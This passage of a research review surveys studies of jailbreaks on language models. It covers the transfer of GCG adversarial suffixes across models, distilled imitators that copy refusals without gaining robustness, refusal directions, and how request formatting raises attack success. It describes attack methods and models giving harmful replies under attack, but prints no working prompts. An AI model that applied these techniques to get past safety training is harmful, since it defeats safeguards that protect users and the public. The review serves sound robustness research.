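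They found no such phrase. For short answers, almost all of the change was in the first token, where the probability of the token that begins the false answer ("BBC" in the example) rose by 0.72 to 0.94. The instruction made the false answer likely enough that the objection never began, rather than replacing an objecting phrase with an agreeable one. The search therefore had to target the false answer to each question, and it succeeded on 98% to 100% of the main set of passages.

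The study also shows that losses are hard to compare between models. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues developed a single string per model for use on many passages. The final loss was 0.012 for Llama and 1.643 for Gemma, more than a hundred times higher, yet the strings worked on 97% of new passages for Llama and 91% for Gemma. If loss measured only resistance, that difference would suggest that Gemma was far more resistant. The split offers a simpler explanation, that much of Gemma's loss reflects how it words or ends its answers.

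A low loss did not guarantee success either. In one case the search on Llama reached a loss of 0.008, which makes the target answer almost certain at the start of the reply, and the model still gave the true answer. On the same 60 items, targets that invited the model to explain itself had a success rate of 75%, compared with 100% for a bare answer followed by a full stop and the end of the turn. When the models had room to continue, they often stated the false claim and then argued against it. Similarly, the newer chat models in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues began agreeably and then gave nothing useful.

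With longer answers, the decision came after the opening. The instruction had its greatest effect at a median of 15 tokens into the reply, and the false answer first appeared at a median of 22. A target that covers only the first few words would have ended before the decision.

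## Copying a model's refusals without its robustness

The experiments on openings tried to make suffixes transfer better, but it was also unclear how well suffixes transferred in the first place, because the best-known results, from Zou and colleagues, came from a handful of commercial models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried Zou and colleagues' 2023 method on 13 open models ("trigger" is their word for an adversarial suffix). They also trained a model to imitate the replies of a robust chat model, then attacked the copy, which helps to show whether the way a model refuses has much to do with its resistance to attack.

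### Nine suffixes and 13 models

Meade and colleagues ran the GCG search on three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used successfully: Vicuna 7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They developed three suffixes on each set because the result of a single search might be unrepresentative. Each search used 25 harmful requests and could run for up to 24 hours. They then tested the lowest-loss suffix on the same 25 requests and used Llama Guard to grade the responses.

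Their measure of success is the rise in ASR that the suffix causes:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

Subtracting the baseline matters because some of the models gave harmful replies even without a jailbreak. Koala 7B, an early open chat model, did so for 32% of the 25 requests.

The mean rise in harmful replies was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-β. These models had also given no harmful replies without a suffix, so none of the nine suffixes obtained any, even for the requests used in the search. The suffixes transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets also transferred somewhat to Guanaco 7B. OpenChat 3.5 mostly resisted them.

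The results are consistent with the original measurements, because a suffix can work on several models it was not developed on and still fail on most others. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched in the meantime. Later work still treats transfer as a fact to be explained, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* calls it "empirically well-established".

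The method may also have understated transfer. Zou and colleagues found that transfer peaked around the middle of a search and then declined as the loss kept falling. Meade and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss, and their searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the original work. Some of their suffixes may therefore have transferred less well than earlier ones from the same search.

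### Transfer within a family

Six of the 13 models had received safety training through preference optimisation: two sizes each of Gemma and Llama 2, and two versions of Starling. Meade and colleagues also developed suffixes on these models, using one or two models at a time. The table gives the mean rise in ASR, in percentage points, across three suffixes.

| Source | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Starling-α | Starling-β |
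|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 50.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Starling-α | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Starling-β | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| Both Gemmas | 14.7 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Both Llamas | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
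| Both Starlings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 | 24.0 |

Suffixes from one size of Llama 2, 7B or 13B, never worked on the other. Only the transfer from 7B to 13B is a fair test, because the 7B suffixes did work on their own model, with a rise of 29.3 points, while the 13B suffixes hardly worked on theirs.

Some suffixes work on both sizes, but a search on one size alone didn't find one. When the search used the two Llamas together, two of its three suffixes failed on both. All the successes behind the table's averages therefore come from the third, which must have succeeded on 14 of the 25 requests with the 7B model and nine with the 13B model.

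If a shared style were enough for transfer, suffixes should have transferred between the two Llama 2 models in this experiment, because models from one family tend to share habits. Modarres and colleagues found pairs of Llama models fairly hard to tell apart, and in the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, two sizes of Llama 3.1 declined in nearly the same words. Nobody measured the styles of the two Llama 2 models, but it would be surprising if they differed more than those of, say, Llama 2 and Vicuna.

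The Starling results suggest the same thing. Suffixes from Starling-β raised the ASR on Starling-α by 48 points, more than Starling-α's own suffixes did, but suffixes from Starling-α did not raise the ASR on Starling-β. A measure of stylistic similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference. The style term in the loss could differ between the two models because it depends on each target's own habits, but a simpler explanation may be that Starling-α was easier to attack in general. In the table, it was weak against suffixes from several sources, including OpenChat 3.5, the model it was built from (a rise of 54.7 points). Starling-β, which uses the same chat template and system message, was hard to attack with suffixes from any other model.

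### An imitator of Llama 2 Chat

Meade and colleagues wanted to see whether a model trained to imitate Llama 2 7B Chat would inherit its robustness against suffixes. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat or safety training, on single-turn ShareGPT conversations with replies from Llama 2 7B Chat added. ShareGPT is a collection of exchanges that ChatGPT users had made public. They called the resulting model DistilLlama2-7B.

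The researchers first gave the imitation ordinary harmful requests from five collections, with no attack. It gave a harmful reply to one of the 100 requests from one collection and to none from the others, an average of 0.20% across the five. On this test, it was nearly as safe as Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave no harmful replies, and safer than Starling-β.

Meade and colleagues then ran the suffix search directly on each model. After 100 steps, ASR had not risen for Llama 2 7B Chat but had risen by at least 40 points for its imitator. The paper shows the imitator's values only in a plot, but 40 points already exceeds the 29.3 that full-length searches reached on the original. The table compares the imitator with other models, some of which they trained and some of which others released.

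| Model | Safety training | Harmful replies without an attack (%) | Rise in ASR after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.00 | 0 |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimisation | 1.02 | 0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning on Llama 2 Chat's replies | 0.20 | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning with 2,000 safety examples | 2.10 | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on examples generated from written guidelines | 4.81 | 40 or more |
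| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's replies | 12.02 | 40 or more |

On DistilLlama2-7B and three other fine-tuned models, the suffixes worked even better on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the requests used in the search. They worked about as well on three of the four other collections.

A model that learns to produce another model's refusals therefore does not gain that model's robustness. This also weakens the idea that Llama 2 Chat resists suffixes because of how it words its replies. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning on another model's replies passes on much of that model's style. If Llama 2 Chat's protection came mainly from its reluctance to begin with "Sure, here is", its imitator should have picked up a good part of that protection.

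Meade and colleagues did not compare how the two models begin their replies, which leaves a gap in the argument. It is also unclear from their description whether ChatGPT's original replies stayed in the training data, where they could have taught the imitator more agreeable ways to begin. Measuring each model's style term directly would settle the matter.

### Why a good copy can be fragile

Fine-tuning on a teacher's replies makes the student's distribution approach the teacher's on the training prompts. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average over those prompts of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

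KL = Σ P_teacher(y | x) × ln [P_teacher(y | x) / P_student(y | x)]

where the sum runs over possible replies y. The divergence gives almost no weight to replies that the teacher would almost never write, and the average leaves out prompts that are absent from the training data. A suffix search looks for exactly such a combination, a strange prompt followed by a compliant reply.

Suppose that, for some harmful request, the teacher would begin with the target opening once in a billion replies and the student once in a thousand. If they are otherwise alike, the divergence between them is only about 0.001 nats, so training puts almost no pressure on the student to close the gap. But an attacker's search starts at a loss of 20.7 nats on the teacher and 6.9 on the student, so it has to reduce the loss much less on the student.

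A test with ordinary requests would hardly detect this difference, because Meade and colleagues always used the model's most likely next token. A model that favours the first word of a refusal by 60% to 40% then looks as safe as one that favours it by a billion to one. The 0.20% and 0.00% in the table show that both models are more likely to refuse than comply, but give little indication of how much more likely.

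Some newer distillation methods cover more of the student's possible replies. In on-policy distillation, which *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) uses to defend against jailbreaks, the student writes the reply and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. The loss is weighted by the student's probabilities, so it penalises continuations that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. In the invented example, this loss would heavily penalise the student's one compliant reply in a thousand. But training on ordinary prompts would still leave out the strange ones, so the choice of prompts matters as much as which model's probabilities weight the loss.

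### Preference optimisation as the explanation

Meade and colleagues mainly distinguish models trained by preference optimisation, which they found very hard to jailbreak, from models trained only by fine-tuning. The training method could plausibly matter because fine-tuning only raises the probability of good replies, while preference optimisation also lowers the probability of bad ones. This might widen the margin that an adversarial suffix has to overcome.

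Their one controlled comparison does not support this. In a revised version of the paper, they trained two versions of a small model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, on the same human preference data, one by fine-tuning and one by DPO. The DPO version gave fewer harmful replies to ordinary requests (2.76% compared with 8.26%), but suffix search broke both versions equally fast, and the final rise in ASR was similar. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. They may be right, but DPO alone did not make this model more robust to the attack.

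Starling-α was easy to attack despite its preference training, and so was GPT-3.5. The robust models, Gemma and Llama 2, also differ from the fine-tuned ones in more than method. Google and Meta probably used far more safety data and more rounds of training on them than anyone used on Saferpaca or the imitator. The comparison shows that whatever Google and Meta did worked better against this attack, but not which part of it was responsible.

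The amount of safety data may also matter, but the evidence is thin. Among the four fine-tuned models in the table above, the rate of harmful replies to ordinary requests ranged from 0.20% for the imitator to 12.02% for Vicuna, yet all four were jailbroken within 100 steps. Better coverage of plain refusals therefore did not visibly improve robustness. But Meade and colleagues did not vary the amount of safety data while holding the rest of the training fixed, and they did not build any of their own training sets around jailbreak attempts.

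### How far the result depends on the attack

Meade and colleagues attacked the imitator only with GCG, so it might have held up better against persuasion or role-play. They also tested transfer with two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by mutation and recombination. In their tests, AutoDAN prompts developed on Vicuna succeeded on 97.3% of requests to Guanaco 7B and on none to Llama 2 7B Chat. AutoDAN's developers had reported 70.6% and 6.4%. The exact rates are evidently hard to reproduce, but Llama 2 was by far the more resistant target in both sets of results.

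The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because of how the replies were graded. Llama Guard graded at most the first 64 tokens of each reply, nobody checked its verdicts by hand, and the researchers did not assess whether the replies were useful. Zhu and colleagues later showed that attacks of this kind often produce replies that begin agreeably but then offer nothing helpful. Some of the imitator's 40 points may come from such replies. Even so, after 100 steps, a model whose replies begin agreeably is behaving very differently from one that still refuses.

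Yang and colleagues' revised search succeeded on most requests when they ran it directly on the teacher, Llama 2 7B Chat. The teacher is therefore better thought of as taking more effort to jailbreak than its imitator, rather than as immune.

### Distilled reasoning models

Distillation became much more common in 2025, when DeepSeek released small models trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 (a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers). *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1 went through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. The small models, which are Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, had no documented safety training of their own.

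Several studies found that these students were less safe than the models they were built from. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a distilled model did worse than the original model in every safety test, and the paper recommends further safety training after distillation. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports the same decline in safety for two Qwen students. Under the simplest attack, the ASR was 27.1% for the 1.5B student and 51.4% for the 7B one, substantially higher than for their base models. The study identifies the safety coverage of the distillation data as a key factor.

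The loss was small in one set of Chinese-language tests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation lowered six models' average accuracy at identifying risky content from 76.17% to 74.00%, and that added safety training raised it to 83.12%. However, recognising risky content is a different skill from refusing to produce it. Cao and colleagues found that models can still distinguish harmful requests after they stop refusing them.

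This evidence is a less clean test of inheritance than the Llama 2 experiment, because R1 had little robustness to pass on. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 answered a substantial share of harmful requests and seemed much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. A student model with little robustness may have inherited that weakness from R1. It may also have lost some of its base model's caution, as often happens when developers fine-tune a chat model on harmless data.

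*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested distillation as a defence, training models on a teacher's responses to make them resist jailbreaks in several languages. Jailbreaks succeeded more often afterwards. The paper attributes this to borderline examples in the training data, weaknesses of the teacher that the students amplified, and the students forgetting earlier training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the harm, and for two models jailbreaks succeeded less often than before distillation, although reasoning still suffered. Training on copied replies can therefore improve safety, but the choice of examples seems to matter a great deal.

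Copying can also help attackers. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), jailbreaks developed on distilled models transferred better than those developed on the original source models. A copy that lacks its teacher's robustness may still resemble the teacher enough internally for attackers to use it to develop jailbreaks that work on the teacher.

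## Similar internal representations as a rival explanation

Two models with different response styles may still process a request in similar ways internally, and a jailbreak that exploits a flaw in that processing should then work on both. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this explanation on 20 models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Their revision for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, argues that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations, not because of incidental flaws in safety training.

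### Two million replies

Angell and colleagues tested open-weight chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques, including role-play, persuasion, ciphers and previously published suffixes, to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They drew ten replies to every input from every model, just over two million in all. GPT-4o mini, following StrongREJECT's grading instructions, scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

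Models respond inconsistently to jailbreaks, so scoring only one reply per input would have been unreliable. For nearly one input in five, the ten replies' scores ranged from 0 to 1. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten replies were far too few to detect rare harmful ones.

The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores, and counted it as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5. They measured how well strength on the source predicts success on the target using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

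Suppose two jailbreaks with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source work on the target, while two others with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 fail. There are four ways to pair a working jailbreak with a failing one, and the working one is stronger in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 1% work on the target, but these are the 1% that were strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1. When Angell and colleagues report strong transfer between two models, they mean that the same jailbreaks tend to work on both.

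### Comparing models by their neighbours

Comparing two models' activations directly is difficult, because the models may have different numbers of them and there is no set correspondence between one model's activations and the other's. Angell and colleagues instead looked at which prompts produced similar activations within each model. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations.

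These lists of nearest neighbours form a graph, with an arrow from each prompt to each of its neighbours. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of arrows for two models, the similarity of the models is the number of arrows in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

m = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

A tiny example has four prompts with one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
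|---|---|---|
| Keep bread fresh | Bake a cake | Bake a cake |
| Bake a cake | Keep bread fresh | Keep bread fresh |
| Translate a letter | Correct a recipe's spelling | Correct a recipe's spelling |
| Correct a recipe's spelling | Translate a letter | Bake a cake |

Three arrows are the same in both models. The arrow from the last prompt points to another language task in model 1 and to another recipe in model 2. There are five different arrows in total, so m = 3/5 = 0.6.

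If two models share a fraction a of their neighbours, their similarity is m = a / (2 − a). Two unrelated sets of lists would share about 1% of neighbours by chance, giving a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which is the similarity when two thirds of the neighbours are shared.

They used harmless prompts so that the measure would not simply reflect whether two models refuse the same requests. But the measure may still pick up some response style. At the last token before the reply, a model's activations probably contain information about the reply's form, because the model is about to generate the opening. A habit that never varies, such as beginning every reply with "Sure", would make little difference, since it might shift all the activations by the same amount and leave the distances between them unchanged. A habit that depends on the prompt,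 such as using lists for recipes and paragraphs for history, could bring the activations for some prompts closer together, so two models that share such habits could appear more similar than they otherwise would.

The researchers also chose to measure similarity at four fifths of the models' depth because similarity there predicted transfer best. This makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance.

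### Similar models share vulnerabilities

No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similar representations therefore seem to be enough for two models to share vulnerabilities, but they are not required. Angell described the overall correlation between similarity and transfer as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with model size.

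The evidence for this effect of size is thin. Only six of the 20 models are that large (three Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma), and they form 15 pairs. The full set of 380 pairs also counts each pair twice, once in each direction, although the researchers averaged the AUROC over both directions and similarity is the same either way. That leaves 190 distinct pairs, which are far from independent because each model appears in 19 of them.

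Pairs of models from the same family were more similar than pairs from different families. Models in a family often share much of their training data, and developers sometimes distil one from another. They also tend to share response habits and safety training, so the correlation alone cannot establish which of these shared features matters.

A listener at the talk gave a hypothetical counterexample in which a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only after it. Angell agreed that such counterexamples were possible. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models come close to being real counterexamples, since probes from the original models still recognised harmful requests in fine-tuned versions that had largely stopped refusing them.

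The revised paper also found that persona-style attacks, which set up a role or an invented situation in ordinary language, transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode the request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes this to natural-language attacks exploiting representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. Some of the difference may arise simply because a model that cannot decode a request cannot give a harmful answer to it. In an example from the talk, a model given a request with all its vowels removed replied with advice of no use to an attacker.

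Matching opening phrases do not easily explain why persona-style attacks succeed, because many of these attacks do not aim for a particular opening. Persuasion also transferred well in Xu and colleagues' survey. Mismatched openings could at most explain why attacks that aim for particular words, such as most optimised suffixes, fail to transfer.

### Making a source model resemble its target

A correlation doesn't show whether similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity. In each of three experiments, they took two models from different families and fine-tuned the source model on the target's replies to about 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals, so they added 5,120 refusals that the source model itself had written. They sent the target no harmful requests when collecting the training data.

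When Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, the two models' similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, their lists of 100 neighbours then shared about 59 prompts on average, up from 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, where Qwen2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen2.5 7B. In a control experiment, distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity.

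The researchers then took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and calculated their average success on the teacher. This average rose during training in all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for "strong".

For the fixed set of 10,329 inputs, however, a higher average reflects only a change in which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student. The teacher and the jailbreaks stayed the same, so no jailbreak became more effective against the teacher. Suppose ten jailbreaks are strong on the student at first and five of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 50%. If training makes the student resist three of the five that fail on the teacher, seven strong jailbreaks remain and the rate rises to 71%. The student is now a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses, which helps an attacker choose among known jailbreaks, but this is a narrower result than the word "transfer"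 suggests.

Angell gave an example that fits this pattern. A well-known role-play jailbreak called AIM worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but not on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen became much more resistant to AIM after training on Llama's harmless replies. It had seen none of Llama's refusals, unlike the student in Meade and colleagues' experiment, which copied its teacher's refusals but gained no robustness against suffixes. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions from this one jailbreak. When a listener asked whether the robustness came from Llama specifically or was a side effect of further training, Angell replied that the evidence could not settle this. Training Qwen on a less robust teacher's replies would help to answer the question.

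Angell and colleagues' other test is stronger evidence of a causal effect because it used new attacks. They used GCG to develop suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes from the distilled students transferred better to the teacher in all three pairs. According to Angell, the improvement was marginal for the smallest pair, close to 50% for the next and larger still for the biggest.

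### Did the student copy representations or style?

Sun and colleagues found that training a model on another model's replies also copies much of that model's style. The distillation experiment therefore changed both the student's internal representations and its response habits, and either change could explain why suffixes transferred better. This is an inference from the experiment's design, since the 2025 version of the paper reports no measurement of the students' style.

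A shared style could plausibly help these suffixes in particular to transfer, because the loss in a suffix search includes a style term. After distillation, the student probably used openings that also came naturally to the teacher, so a suffix that made the student likely to produce one of them would have had less stylistic mismatch to overcome on the teacher. The choice of target text makes this more likely. Angell and colleagues aimed for replies that the distilled student had produced, which probably resembled the teacher's in wording, rather than a stock phrase such as "Sure, here is".

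The student may also have picked up the teacher's tendency to comply or refuse, which is distinct from both style and similarity in the sense of shared neighbours. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, set out to measure how much unwanted behaviour a student acquires in this way. They steered the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B to alter their behaviour to varying degrees, then distilled students using only harmless data. A similar experiment could vary how readily a teacher complies while keeping the style of its harmless replies as constant as possible.

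An experiment could separate style from content by training four copies of the same student on different sets of harmless replies.

| Training set | Content of the replies | Style of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Teacher's | Teacher's |
| B | Teacher's | Student's |
| C | Student's | Teacher's |
| D | Student's | Student's |

A third model would rewrite the answers for sets B and C, and a classifier like Sun and colleagues' would check that the rewriting had worked. This check is essential because paraphrased answers often remain recognisable. The researchers would then measure each copy's neighbour similarity to the teacher, how often it used the teacher's openings, and how well new suffixes transferred from it. If suffixes from C transferred as well as those from A, copying the style would be enough to explain the improvement. If B did as well as A, while C did no better than D, style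 would not be the cause. Testing the same suffixes on an unrelated model would show whether the training improves transfer to models in general or only to the teacher.

One weakness of this design is that training on the teacher's style could also change the student's representations. A second experiment could avoid this by adjusting only the student's last step, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama 2. This could give the student some of the teacher's wording without changing its activations for any given prompt, so neighbour similarity would stay the same. Chen and colleagues' adjustment also made a model refuse more, so the researchers would have to hold the probability of complying constant. Any improvement in transfer would then be due to style.

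Evidence about the role of style is less direct. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports that including one model's replies in an attack did not noticeably favour that model. If matching a model's style mattered a great deal, including its replies should have had a visible effect. However, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, and quoting a model's replies in a prompt is different from aiming for an opening that the model tends to use.

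### Pushing a request away from refusal

Other researchers have looked inside a single model to see what a successful jailbreak changes. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on four models. For each model, the researchers developed 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in total, and tested each suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on one model.

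To find the refusal direction v, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. If a is the activation vector for a request alone and a′ the vector for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push is

push = a · v − a′ · v

A large push means the suffix moved the request far from refusal. The researchers also measured how closely each request initially aligned with the refusal direction, and how far the suffix moved the activations at right angles to that direction. They used all three measures in a logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would work. The table gives the coefficients, with each measure scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for suffixes developed on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen.

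| Predictor | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of β means that increasing a measure by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β when the other measures are at their averages. For the push, the odds are multiplied by about 21 on Qwen and 2.9 on Llama 3.2. The push was the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, where the request's initial alignment was stronger. All the coefficients in the table are statistically significant except alignment on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between the two requests predicted very little.

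The results for transfer between models were less clear. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. So few of Qwen's suffixes transferred that none of the three measures was a significant predictor. Neighbour similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry, and neither can similarity of style.

These results suggest that a suffix works mainly by changing the decision to refuse, and that its wording matters less. But the explanation is partly circular. The researchers measured the push away from refusal at the end of the prompt, just before the reply, and a suffix that is about to produce compliance will almost inevitably have reduced the signs of refusal there. Using the finding to improve the search helped only slightly. When the researchers also rewarded a larger push, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% of the combinations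 tested, and it fell below the original rate when they weighted the push too heavily.

The refusal direction may itself contain information about wording. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as refusing hate speech, declining a task that the model cannot perform and asking for missing information. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them to the activations had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and made it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Some made the model cite a policy, while others made it ask for clarification or deflect the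 request.

Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into smaller features and found that many kinds of refusal share a core set, alongside more specialised features linked to particular subjects and styles. This suggests that the decision to refuse and the form of the refusal are partly separate inside a model, much as they are in the formula for P(y | x). A jailbreak could therefore weaken the shared core in several models even if each refuses in its own way. However, the study compared kinds of refusal within each model, so it does not show that differences in stock refusals between models arise in the same way.

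Different jailbreaks may also work through a common mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from the activations for one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. Angell suspects several mechanisms, with suffixes mainly suppressing the refusal direction and persona-style attacks exploiting the conflict between being helpful and being harmless.

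### Attacks that depend on their source

Suffixes do not always transfer easily between closely related models, which suggests that similar representations are not enough for every kind of transfer. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one such case, with Llama 2 7B Chat as the source and Llama 2 13B Chat as the target. Meade and colleagues had found no transfer at all between these two models.

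Lin and colleagues measured how much each part of a prompt affected the model's perception of the user's intent. They added an unfinished sentence about the intent, removed the prompt's tokens one at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction for the missing word changed. For one harmful request, a 19-token GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model but only 35% on the target. The target therefore gave more weight to the words that revealed the harmful purpose. They found a similar drop, from 67% to 43%, for PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes readable text around the request.

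When Lin and colleagues swapped the suffix's two halves, its share of the effect fell from 63% to 40% even on the source model. They conclude that a long search fits the suffix to that model's exact parameters, and they partly blame the fixed target reply, as Yang and colleagues do. The percentages come from a single request, but they illustrate how a suffix can stop working on a closely related model even when the two models respond in the same style.

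Angell and colleagues did not include Llama 2 in their sample, so the neighbour similarity of these two models is unknown, though it is probably fairly high because they belong to the same family. The two sets of results are compatible if the same role-play prompts tend to work on similar models, while a suffix search exploits details that even closely related models do not share. Angell also said that suffixes transfer less well than the original research on them suggested.

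Internal representations seem to help predict which jailbreaks will transfer from a model to its fine-tuned versions. In *One Leak Away* (2025), probes used the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version of it. On a version left out of the probes' training, their accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onwards. Fine-tuning can change a model's style considerably, so this result suggests that some vulnerabilities survive such changes. But the probes may partly have detected jailbreaks that are strong on any model.

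Attacks on the activations themselves depend even more on the source. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks that altered a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. The paper proves for a simple case that two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to such an attack. A rotation illustrates why. Suppose that one network turns an input x into activations g(x) and then into an output h(g(x)). A second network rotates the activations by R and undoes the rotation before producing its output, so it gives the same answer to every input. Adding a vector δ to the activations then changes the two outputs to

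h(g(x) + δ) and h(g(x) + R⁻¹δ)

The same change to the activations therefore pushes the two networks in different directions. Neighbour similarity would not reveal this, because a rotation preserves all distances, so the two networks would still have the maximum score of 1. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, concludes that attacks on representations transfer only when the models' internal geometries are aligned.

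A jailbreak written as text changes the input x, so it would work equally well on both networks, however differently they represented that input. Two models can therefore share a vulnerability without similar representations if they respond to the relevant prompts in the same way. This may be why some pairs of models with dissimilar representations showed strong transfer in Angell and colleagues' study.

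## When the formatting of a request weakens refusal

Users often say what form an answer should take. In "create a list of ways to keep bread fresh", "create a list" asks for a format and the rest states the subject. The format should not affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether it does.

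### Taking the style out of a request

Their measure, ASR inflation, compares two versions of the same request:

inflation = ASR(style and intent) − ASR(intent alone)

The requests came from seven public benchmarks: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest, MaliciousInstruct, StrongREJECT and MedSafetyBench. GPT-4o cut each request down to its core intent, using only the request's own words, and the words it removed counted as style. A second model checked that the short version still followed from the original. About 4% of requests had nothing to remove. Both versions of the other 2,134 went to 36 chat models without any jailbreak, and GPT-4o graded the replies.

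The attack success rate (ASR) was higher with the original wording in 32 of the 36 models. This inflation was largest in Mistral models, followed by the distilled DeepSeek models, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. Gemma and Llama showed little inflation, and in some cases the original wording lowered their ASR. Inflation occurred on all seven benchmarks, and on SORRY-Bench and MedSafetyBench it affected 34 models. Two other graders, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, gave similar results.

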